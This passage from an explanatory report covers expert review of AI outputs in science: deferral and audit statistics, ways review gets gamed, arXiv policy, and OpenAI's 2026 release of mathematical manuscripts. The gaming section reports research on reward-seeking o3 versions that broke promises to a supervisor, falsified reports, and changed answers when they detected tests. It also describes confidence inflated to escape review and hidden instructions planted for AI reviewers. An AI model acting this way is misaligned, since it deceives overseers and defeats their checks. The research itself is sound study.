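| 20 | 15 | 75% | 54% |
| 40 | 28 | 70% | 56% |

A policy based on observed accuracy stops sending high-confidence answers to the expert after the first row, so the estimate stays at 100%, and about 300 of the next 1,000 such answers will be wrong. The other rows show what the laboratory would have found if it had kept reviewing. This kind of luck is common. At 70% accuracy, there is a 17% chance that the first five answers are all right and a 53% chance that at least four are, which is enough to reach 80%.

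An unlucky start does much less harm. If the model were 90% accurate but got two of the first five wrong, the reviews would continue and the estimate would recover.

The last column is a safer basis for the decision. It gives the lowest true accuracy at which a record this good would still occur 5% of the time. After five right answers, this lower estimate is only 55%, so the reviews continue. If the model is accurate enough to trust, the laboratory can find out fairly soon, because 14 right answers in a row raise the lower estimate to 80%, as do 21 out of 22.

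Checking the estimate after every review creates many chances to be misled by luck, so Saketos and colleagues, whose queue model uses this idea, set a stricter bound. Over 100,000 questions, their formula requires 63 right answers in a row to reach 80%. They also tested a version that uses the observed average instead. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 and was generally highest in the runs that sent the fewest questions to experts. Across all their tests, its regret grew about tenfold as the number of questions rose from 10,000 to 100,000, as one would expect if early mistakes were never corrected. The cautious policies' regret grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4.

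Too much caution wastes reviews, and a somewhat less strict bound had the lowest regret in eight of nine tests. Even a cautious policy eventually stops reviewing answers it has found to be safe, so no review will reveal a later drop in their accuracy.

### When the model or the questions change

The same confidence score can mean different things for different models and subjects. The share of matching answers was nearly useless on Saketos and colleagues' medical questions. On school mathematics, it was close to the true accuracy for the smaller of two Qwen3 models, but the larger model was still overconfident at high scores. A laboratory therefore needs to recheck its cut-off when it upgrades its model or moves into a new field.

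Extra labels from the old field may not help. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of clothing and will also have to handle pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling some pictures of each kind was enough to estimate the program's errors to the required precision, under an assumed limit on how much the two kinds differ, but labelling only the original pictures was not, however many were labelled.

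A changed base rate can also make a calibrated score misleading. Suppose half of all candidates were valid when a laboratory calibrated its model, and candidates with a score of 80% were valid 80% of the time. The team then starts generating more speculative candidates, of which only 10% are valid. If scores among valid candidates and among invalid candidates are distributed as before, the odds that a candidate with a given score is valid fall by a factor of nine. For a score of 80%, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

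Experts would probably notice a fall in the share of valid proofs, because they would find fewer valid ones among those they review. With the screen that Nie and colleagues built, a fall from 5% to 2% would raise the number of reviews per valid result from 9.4 to 22.7. Nie and colleagues suggest setting the screen's cut-off from a small sample or borrowing it from a similar set of problems. A borrowed cut-off is risky if the new proofs differ from the old ones, because it may reject far more valid proofs than intended, and nobody would see them.

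### When the expert changes

Experts' accuracy can also drift within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of normal cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. At those rates, a reviewer given 950 sound claims would wrongly reject about 164 of them early in the morning and 269 late in the morning. A laboratory that treated the reviewer's verdicts as correct would conclude that the model had got worse.

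Mou and colleagues designed a deferral rule that tracks such changes with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier cases. For each new case, the network receives the case itself and whether the expert was right on the last one she handled. The fatigue-aware system FALCON assumes that accuracy follows a particular type of curve, but Mou and colleagues' network can learn the pattern from its training data.

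The researchers tested the system with simulated experts. They modelled the experts' accuracy on photographs on the records of three real people who had labelled them, but invented three patterns of accuracy for hate speech.

| Simulated expert | Rule that ignores time | Rule that follows the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, first person | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, second person | 91.5% | 93.7% |
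| Photographs, third person | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The system also did better on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day of the week, but the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare. When they replayed the three people's real answers to photographs, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

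Most of the benefit came from learning each expert's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback on whether an expert had been right reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added no more than 0.58 points for the expert who drifted most. A laboratory without long records of its own reviewers should therefore expect smaller gains. The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time, while real fatigue may reduce accuracy more on difficult cases.

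Selective feedback also affects estimates of experts' reliability. If the system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it collects no data on whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. Someone must establish the right answer independently to judge hers, so items with known answers require the least extra work.

### What a clean audit proves

A laboratory can check what its policy is missing by auditing a random sample of the outputs the policy would leave unread.

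If the audit finds no errors in *n* outputs, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, when 1% of outputs are wrong, each output drawn has a 99% chance of being correct, so a sample of 300 contains no errors only about 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, a sample of 30 with no errors rules out only rates above about 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to valid results in a discarded pile. If Zámečník and colleagues audited a random 300 of Bolzano's 3,315 unflagged outputs and found no valid solutions, up to about 1% of the pile, or about 33 solutions, could still be valid. An exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being 9% of the pile, lowers that limit to 31. The limit would be higher if the audit found any valid solutions.

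| Valid solutions found in 300 audits | Highest plausible share | Most that the pile could plausibly contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 33 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 52 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 70 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 86 |

These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every valid solution. If she recognises only 70% of them, the upper limit after a clean audit rises from 33 valid solutions to about 47.

A clean audit of the whole pile is also much weaker evidence about any one part of it. Bolzano's four collections of problems used different models and numbers of attempts, so the screen may have missed more in some than in others. A random sample of 300 would include only about 34 of the 379 unflagged outputs from the STOC 2026 papers. Even if all 34 were worthless, that collection alone could still contain more than 30 valid solutions.

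### Why rare discoveries need larger samples

The rarer something is, the more outputs an expert has to read to see even one example. Estimating how common it is takes several times as many outputs.

| True share | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Reviews to estimate the share to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 140 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,000 |

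The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many positive examples the sample contains. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when 30% of galaxies have spiral arms, but when only 0.1% of discarded compounds would work, it is ten times the rate the laboratory wants to estimate. The last column gives the sample size that would contain about 15 positive examples.

A laboratory can reduce the work by auditing the more promising discarded candidates more often, as long as it gives every candidate some chance of selection. It then has to correct for the unequal chances when it calculates the total.

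### Correcting a model's count with a few expert labels

Sometimes a team mainly wants a total, such as how many galaxies in a survey have spiral arms. Counting the model's labels is precise but may be biased, while a small expert sample is unbiased but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them:

corrected share = model's share across all items + average of (expert's label − model's label) in the expert sample

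A label is 1 for a spiral and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model calls 30% of 100,000 galaxies spirals, and an expert checks 400 chosen at random.

| In the sample of 400 | Expert: spiral | Expert: not spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Model: spiral | 96 | 32 |
| Model: not spiral | 12 | 260 |

The model wrongly labeled 32 galaxies as spirals and missed 12 actual spirals, so it overcounted by 20 in 400, or 5 percentage points. The corrected share is 25%, or 25,000 galaxies.

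| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | ±0.3 points |
| Expert's labels alone | 27% | ±4.4 points |
| Both combined | 25% | ±3.2 points |

The model's tiny margin ignores its bias. The expert's own figure is a little high because the sample happened to contain more apparent spirals than the survey as a whole, 32% instead of 30%. The combined estimate corrects for that as well. Its margin depends mainly on how much the expert and the model disagree:

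margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the disagreements ÷ expert labels + variance of the model's labels ÷ all items)

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, treating the human classifications as correct. The method needed 189 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without it. For a question about protein structure that used AlphaFold's predictions, the figures were 316 and 799. In every application, the interval based on predictions alone did not contain the true value.

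The method works with any model, however biased, but the expert labels must be a random sample from the same population. The basic version also needs a model that did not train on those labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) lets a team use the same labels for training and correction, and it gave narrower and more stable intervals on galaxy images.

A poor model can make the combined estimate less precise than the expert's labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight, which can be close to zero if those labels help little. In the galaxy example, the best weight is about 0.7, which narrows the margin from 3.2 points to 2.9.

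A team can also estimate in advance how many labels it will save. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the saving is roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the truth, and give a formula for it based on the base rate and the model's two error rates. For a model that recognises 80% of valid candidates and 90% of invalid ones, the saving is about 48% when 30% of candidates are valid but only 5% when 1% are. The method therefore helps most with common categories and does little to reduce the large samples that rare discoveries need.

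The margin can also be far too small when disagreements are rare. If the expert and the model agree on all 400 galaxies, the formula gives a margin of almost zero, even though the model could still be wrong about nearly 1% of the survey. The 3/*n* rule is safer in that case.

### Choosing which items the expert labels

The expert's labels are more informative if she concentrates on items the model is likely to get wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own chance of review and use that chance to weight the correction:

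corrected share = average over all items of [model's label + (expert's label − model's label) ÷ chance of review]

The second term applies only to items the expert reviews. If an item had a 1-in-50 chance of review, its correction counts 50 times, because it stands for about 50 similar items. The total therefore stays unbiased even though the expert sees more doubtful items than in a random sample. The total is most precise when the chance of review is proportional to the expected size of the model's error. For yes-or-no labels, that size is the square root of the probability that the model is wrong.

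Overconfidence can make the estimate unreliable. If the model assigns a label very high confidence, the expert might have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing it. If she does see it and it is wrong, that one mistake changes the estimated total by 1,000. Zrnic and Candès limit this effect by mixing each item's targeted chance of review with a chance that is the same for every item. They tune the mixture on past data when they have some, and use half and half by default when the model is updated as labels come in. If the average chance of review is 2%, the half-and-half mixture guarantees every item at least a 1% chance, so no correction counts more than 100 times.

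Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show why the mixture of targeted and random sampling must be chosen carefully. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rating from survey data, using a model trained on few examples. Its uncertainty scores were so poor that targeting gave a less precise estimate than choosing people at random. Their method estimates the size of the model's errors, allows for that estimate being wrong, and picks the mixture with the smallest expected variance. With enough data and good estimates of the model's errors, it is at least as precise as random sampling.

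Two papers from 2026 refine the choice further. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* calculates the best review probabilities for comparing two groups. In the step-by-step version of Zrnic and Candès's method, items arrive in a fixed order and the expert can't return to skipped ones. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues instead choose each new item from all those still unlabelled, giving every item a minimum chance of selection. This was more efficient in the vast majority of their tests on eight datasets, but simpler methods, including random sampling, sometimes did better.

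### Splitting reviews between audits and suspicious cases

Every audit uses a review that could have gone to a suspicious case. Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 galaxies as spiral or not. It is confident about 9,000 labels, of which 2% are wrong, and doubtful about 1,000, of which 40% are wrong. An expert has time to review 200 labels and picks them at random within each group.

| Confident labels reviewed | Doubtful labels reviewed | Errors caught | 95% margin on the corrected number of spirals |
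|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 12 | ±330 |
| 134 | 66 | 29 | ±260 |
| 100 | 100 | 42 | ±275 |
| 50 | 150 | 61 | ±360 |
| 0 | 200 | 80 | Cannot be calculated |

The first row is what a purely random sample would give on average, and the second is the most precise split. Dividing the reviews equally is almost as precise and catches 13 more errors. Reviewing only doubtful labels catches the most errors but gives no information about the 9,000 confident labels, which contain 180 of the 580 errors.

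An equal split is thus a reasonable start for a laboratory that needs both a good count and fewer errors. If it only wants a warning when the accepted outputs get worse, it can spend less on audits:

minimum audits = 3 ÷ (highest error rate it will tolerate × share of errors the reviewer catches)

Suppose a laboratory accepts 10,000 claims a quarter without review, has 600 expert reviews, and wants to know whether more than 2% of the accepted claims are wrong. If the reviewer catches every error, the laboratory needs 150 reviews to audit accepted claims, and the remaining 450 go to the most suspicious cases.

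Suppose 150 reviews a quarter go to auditing accepted claims instead of checking the 150 least suspicious cases on the original review list. If 30% of those cases are wrong, compared with the usual 0.2% of accepted claims, the switch lets through about 45 extra errors a quarter. Now suppose a model update raises the error rate among accepted claims to 5%. That adds 480 errors a quarter, and 150 audits would almost certainly reveal the problem. If it would otherwise have gone unnoticed for three more quarters, the audits prevent 1,440 errors. They are therefore worthwhile if a change this bad happens more often than about once in eight years.

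This rule assumes that the error rate is steady within each quarter, that errors in the two piles are equally harmful, and that someone will act on a bad result. It also gives only the minimum number of audits. If the usual error rate among accepted claims were 1%, 150 audits would usually include one or two errors, too many for the laboratory to show that the true rate was below 2%. The rule also doesn't protect small groups, so a laboratory that cares about a rare type of claim has to audit that type separately.

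The laboratory would find a problem sooner if it did more of its audits just after adopting a new model version or moving into a new field, instead of spreading them evenly over the year.

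## How can a review policy be gamed?

A review policy can become miscalibrated by accident, but people also have reasons to influence it because it determines whose work gets approval, attention or payment. Submitters gain when weak work passes or attracts a careful reader. Operators of AI systems may prefer that nobody looks closely at certain outputs. Reviewers paid by volume earn more if they spend less time on each output. AI systems trained against a checker tend to produce whatever the checker accepts, valid or not. Much of this involves no lying. For example, a researcher who notices that long papers get more careful readers may write longer papers.

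### When weak work can imitate strong work

In Achim's model of peer review, submitters can weaken a policy without breaking any rule. Researchers know how good their own project is, choose its scope (how much it attempts), and spend the resources needed to produce it. The editor can see the scope but not the quality. She announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope, and tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the time they offer. Reviewers volunteer more time when an average hour of reviewing verifies more knowledge.

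Ambitious work can be worth more, but it also takes longer to check. The editor can use scope to tell strong researchers from weak ones as long as imitation doesn't pay:

weak researcher's gain from the review given to larger projects ≤ extra cost of producing a larger project

AI lowers the cost on the right-hand side.

Suppose a strong and a weak researcher each submit one paper, and reviewers have 11 hours in total. A confirmed result from the strong researcher is worth 10, and one from the weak researcher is worth 5. These values are the same for the researcher and for science. Each hour of checking adds 10 percentage points to a paper's chance of confirmation, up to 80%. Reading ten extra pages takes another hour. For simplicity, the extra pages add no scientific value here, although greater scope does in Achim's model.

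Before AI, writing ten extra pages takes either researcher effort worth 3. The editor gives papers with the extra pages an 80% chance of confirmation and shorter papers a 20% chance. The 60-point increase is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the weak researcher, which only equals the effort, so he has no reason to write the extra pages. It is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the strong researcher, so she writes them. The expected verified value is 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 9.

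AI then cuts the effort of writing ten pages from 3 to 1, so the weak researcher would now benefit from writing the longer paper. The editor has three main ways to respond.

| Editor's policy | Extra pages required | Strong paper confirmed | Weak paper confirmed | Verified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 80% | 20% | 9.0 |
| After AI: narrow the gap in review | 10 | 60% | 40% | 8.0 |
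| After AI: demand longer papers | 30 | 70% | 10% | 7.5 |
| After AI: treat both papers alike | 0 | 55% | 55% | 8.25 |
| If the editor could see quality | 0 | 80% | 30% | 9.5 |

Her best response is to treat both papers alike, but the same 11 hours now produce a verified value of 8.25 instead of 9. Reviewers then see verified value per hour fall from 0.82 to 0.75. If they offer hours in proportion to that figure, they will supply about 10 hours instead of 11, and verified value will fall again, to about 7.6.

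An editor who could see quality would not need the extra pages to separate the two researchers. She could give the strong paper an 80% chance and the weak one 30%, however easy writing became. In the general model with visible quality, making work easier to produce never lowers verified knowledge or reviewer time. It can raise both, because researchers can take on some worthwhile projects that once took too much effort.

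Achim proves that when quality is hidden, there is a level of technology beyond which further cuts in production costs never raise verified knowledge or reviewer time, and can lower both. This holds even if the editor always responds optimally. As costs fall, strong work tends to get less scrutiny than would be most productive, and weak work more. The editor can't preserve a fixed difference in how the two are treated by demanding ever larger projects, because checking them would eventually take more hours than any given budget allows.

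In the example, the decline stops once the editor treats both papers alike, because making papers even easier to write then has no further effect. But the decline can continue indefinitely if strong researchers' ambitious work is relatively quick to check. The editor then has a reason to keep separating strong researchers from weaker ones, and preventing imitation keeps getting harder.

The model doesn't show whether peer review has reached the point where the decline begins. It also assumes that AI reduces the resources needed to produce research but not to check it, which is least true where software can verify the results. A fall in verified knowledge doesn't necessarily leave society worse off overall, since the research also takes fewer resources to produce.

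### Polished writing as a lost signal

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a partial test of the model. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, and used each abstract's wording to estimate whether a language model had helped write it. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they compared the complexity of the writing with whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the work.

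More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores to measure quality.

This supports the first step in Achim's argument, that a feature that takes effort to produce stops being a sign of good work once anyone can produce it easily. The reversal goes further than the model, in which weaker researchers never submit work of greater scope than stronger ones. People with weaker results may rely more on the software, but the study can't establish this because researchers chose whether to use it. Its detection method also misses people who heavily edited the AI's text.

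The later steps are largely untested. Complex writing is different from scope, and Kusumegi and colleagues did not measure reviewers' time or the amount of verified knowledge.

Losing this signal also has a benefit, because polished English partly reflects whether the writer grew up speaking it. After adopting language models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the preprint server, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

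### Influencing who reviews a case

A submitter can also benefit from changing who reviews a case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, study systems in which a trained rule assigns each case to a model or one of several experts. They show that small changes to an input can make the rule choose a worse reviewer, or one the attacker prefers. An expert paid per case could profit from an attack that sends them extra cases.

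Their defence, called SARD, considers every alteration up to a set size for each training example and each possible reviewer, and trains the assignment rule with a penalty based on the most damaging one. It also penalises narrow decisions. Suppose the rule scores a chemist 0.52 and a toxicologist 0.48 for a claim, and a small alteration can move each score by 0.05. The alteration could then put the toxicologist ahead. If training moves the scores to 0.70 and 0.30, the same alteration can no longer change which reviewer ranks first.

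Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with enough data, minimising their training loss leads to the best possible assignments under alterations of the chosen size. The proof also covers models that can represent only a limited set of rules. SARD held up against the attacks in tests on classification, regression and tasks that combined the two.

The size limit makes more sense for images, where a small alteration can be invisible, than for scientific claims. Someone who rewrites a summary so that a chemistry paper looks like a biology paper has made a large change, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also does not stop anyone from flooding experts with ordinary but doubtful cases. Under the queue-based rule described earlier, more outputs go through unread when the queue is long, so a flood could reduce the scrutiny of everyone's work.

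An operator could misuse abstention by making a model appear unsure about cases the operator doesn't want to handle, so that a refusal looks like caution.

Paying reviewers more could ease the shortage, but Achim points out that payment by the hour or per report rewards neither care nor thoroughness. If a careful review takes an hour and a skim takes ten minutes, a reviewer paid per claim can earn six times as much per hour by skimming. If 95% of the claims are sound, she can approve all of them unread and still be right 95% of the time, so her overall accuracy won't reveal the problem. Planted errors can reveal it, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time.

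### AI systems that learn to pass the checker

Repeated attempts can defeat a checker even if nobody intends it. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 10% of invalid proofs, and its mistakes on different proofs are unrelated. A system that makes ten invalid attempts then has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A laboratory should therefore record how many attempts came before the one that passed.

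*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 papers and institutional records, describes a similar problem with AI reviewers. Controlled studies have shown that authors can use repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to get a manuscript a better assessment, and that scores can rise without better evidence. Tests on a fixed set of papers may therefore overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors adapt to it. The survey also reports hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers in some public manuscripts.

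A system can adapt much more thoroughly through training than through retrying. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse.

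In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% rate was close to its usual behaviour. It kept its promise most of the time only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

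Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The study tested intermediate versions of the model rather than the one OpenAI released, so the percentages may not apply to models in use.

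The same pressure could distort a model's stated confidence, because training can shape that too. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right, and a laboratory accepts answers without review if the model states at least 90% confidence. If training rewards each accepted answer with one point, stating 95% always earns the full point, while stating 60% sends the answer to an expert and earns 0.6 points on average.

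A better grader would compare stated confidence with the correct answers. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that is right 60% of the time would average 0.24 if it stated 60% confidence and 0.36 if it stated 95%, so it would score better by reporting its confidence accurately. But this works only for questions with known answers. A model that had learned to maximize its grader's score might be well calibrated on those and overconfident on open scientific questions, where no grader can check it. A laboratory should therefore test stated confidence against expert reviews of real outputs before using it to decide which outputs to leave unreviewed.

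### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Random audits can deter gaming as well as measure errors, but only if the penalty is large enough. If auditors check 2% of accepted claims and catch every error in them, someone who knowingly submits a wrong claim has a 98% chance of not being caught. The penalty would have to be about 50 times the value of acceptance for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain.

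Neither people nor AI systems should be able to predict which claims the auditors will choose. Some models in Højmark and colleagues' tests detected that they were being tested and adjusted their answers. Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing from ordinary outputs after the model has produced them.

Large penalties are risky for newcomers because auditors make mistakes. An established laboratory can survive a wrongful finding against one of its fifty papers, but a newcomer may have only one paper. Newcomers also tend to have less time for an appeal and less help from colleagues. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that safeguards move work and errors from one group to another, and that adopting a safeguard doesn't prove that it deters anyone.

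Submission fees can deter imitation, as its difficulty once did, if they rise with a paper's scope and therefore with the review it receives. In the two-researcher example, the editor could charge 3 for the more thorough review and give the two papers 80% and 30% chances of confirmation. The thorough review would be worth an extra 2.5 to the weak researcher and 5 to the strong one, so only the strong researcher would pay for it. Verified value would return to 9.5. A flat fee on every paper wouldn't do this, because it adds the same amount to both options.

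Most journals that charge a submission fee charge a flat one. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a fee, with a median of $143. Fees are a greater burden for people with less money. If a strong newcomer without a grant feels a charge of 3 as if it were 6, she will turn down the thorough review that her work deserves. Waivers could help if they are easy to apply for.

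Better first screening addresses the cause of the problem, which is that the editor can't see quality. Achim shows that more informative screening never lowers verified knowledge or reviewer time, and that it becomes more valuable as production gets easier. But this result requires a signal that researchers can't manipulate. Reputation is a tempting signal because it is hard to fake quickly, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions now that good writing is a weaker sign of quality.

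If the editor in the example used past publications to judge quality, she would mistake a strong newcomer for a weak researcher. The newcomer's chance of confirmation would be 30%, compared with 55% if she treated everyone alike. Screening the work itself, for instance by rerunning its code, is fairer, but it still favours people who know how to prepare their files.

Requiring evidence at submission works best when the evidence, such as a formal proof, is hard to produce for bad work and quick to check. A long appendix meets neither condition, since AI can write one easily and a reviewer has to read it. The burden on newcomers depends on the evidence required. Code and records of a computer experiment are easy to share if the researcher kept them, but a small group may not be able to afford an extra laboratory experiment.

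The preprint server arXiv has tried both evidence requirements and penalties. According to The Decoder, it now relies on external peer review to filter review articles and position papers in computer science, because it lacks the resources to check them thoroughly itself. This shifts work from its moderators to journals and conferences, and a newcomer has to wait for a journal or conference decision before posting. In May 2026, arXiv also announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain references invented by AI. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

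On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. A quota might also improve the average paper by making people choose their best work, which Lawford, cited by Achim, calls self-screening.

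Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. These figures give no sign that the cap slowed submissions, although one month can't show what would have happened without it. A cap also doesn't limit growth from more people each submitting one or two papers.

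arXiv's limit of two submissions a month applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them, while someone working alone could submit only two. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit, which could hurt newcomers who don't yet know arXiv's rules. Avasthi also objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record.

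Still, few newcomers write more than two papers a month, so the cap probably hinders most of them less than a substantial fee or a policy that favours established names would.

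## What has gone wrong when AI findings outran review?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts presented results on 372 open problems, some of which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Fewer than half of the problems came with a complete formal proof, so much of the checking was left to whoever chose to read the rest.

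### What the release contained

Accounts of the release give different totals because they count different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts and 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups of manuscripts, since one problem can have several. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) rounds the 372 to more than 350 findings. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives neither total and mentions only that "many" of the proofs have a version in Lean.

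Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, published a breakdown four days after the release.

| | Share of the 372 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved, by OpenAI's account | 63% | 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | 100 |
| Complete Lean proof available | 42% | 156 |

Quanta Magazine's figure for formal proofs is lower, at about a third, possibly because it counts manuscripts instead of problems.

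Of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, OpenAI released results on about 9% and claimed full solutions to about 6%. An average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

In the repository's introduction, OpenAI warned readers that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that some results without formal proofs "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science results. The company had set itself a higher standard in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented only ten results, all with Lean proofs, and it took responsibility for their correctness.

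### The first errors

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, as well as a construction used in the other two. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Seventeen problems in 722 manuscripts is about 2%, but the error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many manuscripts readers had checked closely by then. It would be about a third of the checked manuscripts if they had checked 50, and about 3% if they had checked 500. A wrong sign is also easier to spot than a subtle gap in a long argument. Many such mistakes are probably repairable, like those that OSVerify found in OpenAI preprints.

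### Results that rest on other unreviewed results

The most striking example of dependence is OpenAI's 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but the question for fractions was still open.

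On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both supporting results as unconfirmed. The file for one is dated October 7, a day after the release, so OpenAI had probably already revised it. It is unclear whether anyone has confirmed either result since.

If each of the three arguments has a 95% chance of being right, and errors in them are unrelated, the whole proof has about an 86% chance of being right. If each has an 80% chance, the whole proof has about a 51% chance. An expert who carefully reads only the 62 pages will have checked one of the three arguments. A formal proof could leave the same gap if it assumed the two supporting results.

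A new result is much safer to rely on once someone has checked it. Four other papers in the release cite the release's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about where the zeta function equals zero. The proof came with a Lean version, which an outside programmer reran. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim.

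Under the rule for valuing a review, specialists should check the two supporting results before the Hilbert manuscript, because an error in either would probably invalidate the manuscript and could invalidate other work too. But OpenAI released everything at once, so readers had to work out this order themselves.

### How far the checking had got by December

Some of the best-known results have held up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof by October 19, unlike other recent AI proofs. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since re-proved a faster method for multiplying matrices from the same release.

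Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The machine-checked proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

These successes are weak evidence about the roughly 216 problems that had no complete formal proof at the time of release. The other 156 still needed some human attention, because on October 10 nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. If each comparison took an average of two hours, one person could do them all in about eight weeks, far less time than reading the proofs would take.

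Formalisation is getting faster, so machines may well catch up with the remaining proofs, but they are less likely to make them easy to understand. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, tried to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. This one had a Lean certificate, but she found the manuscript so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to state some of the main claims properly, and it pieced them together from all over the paper.

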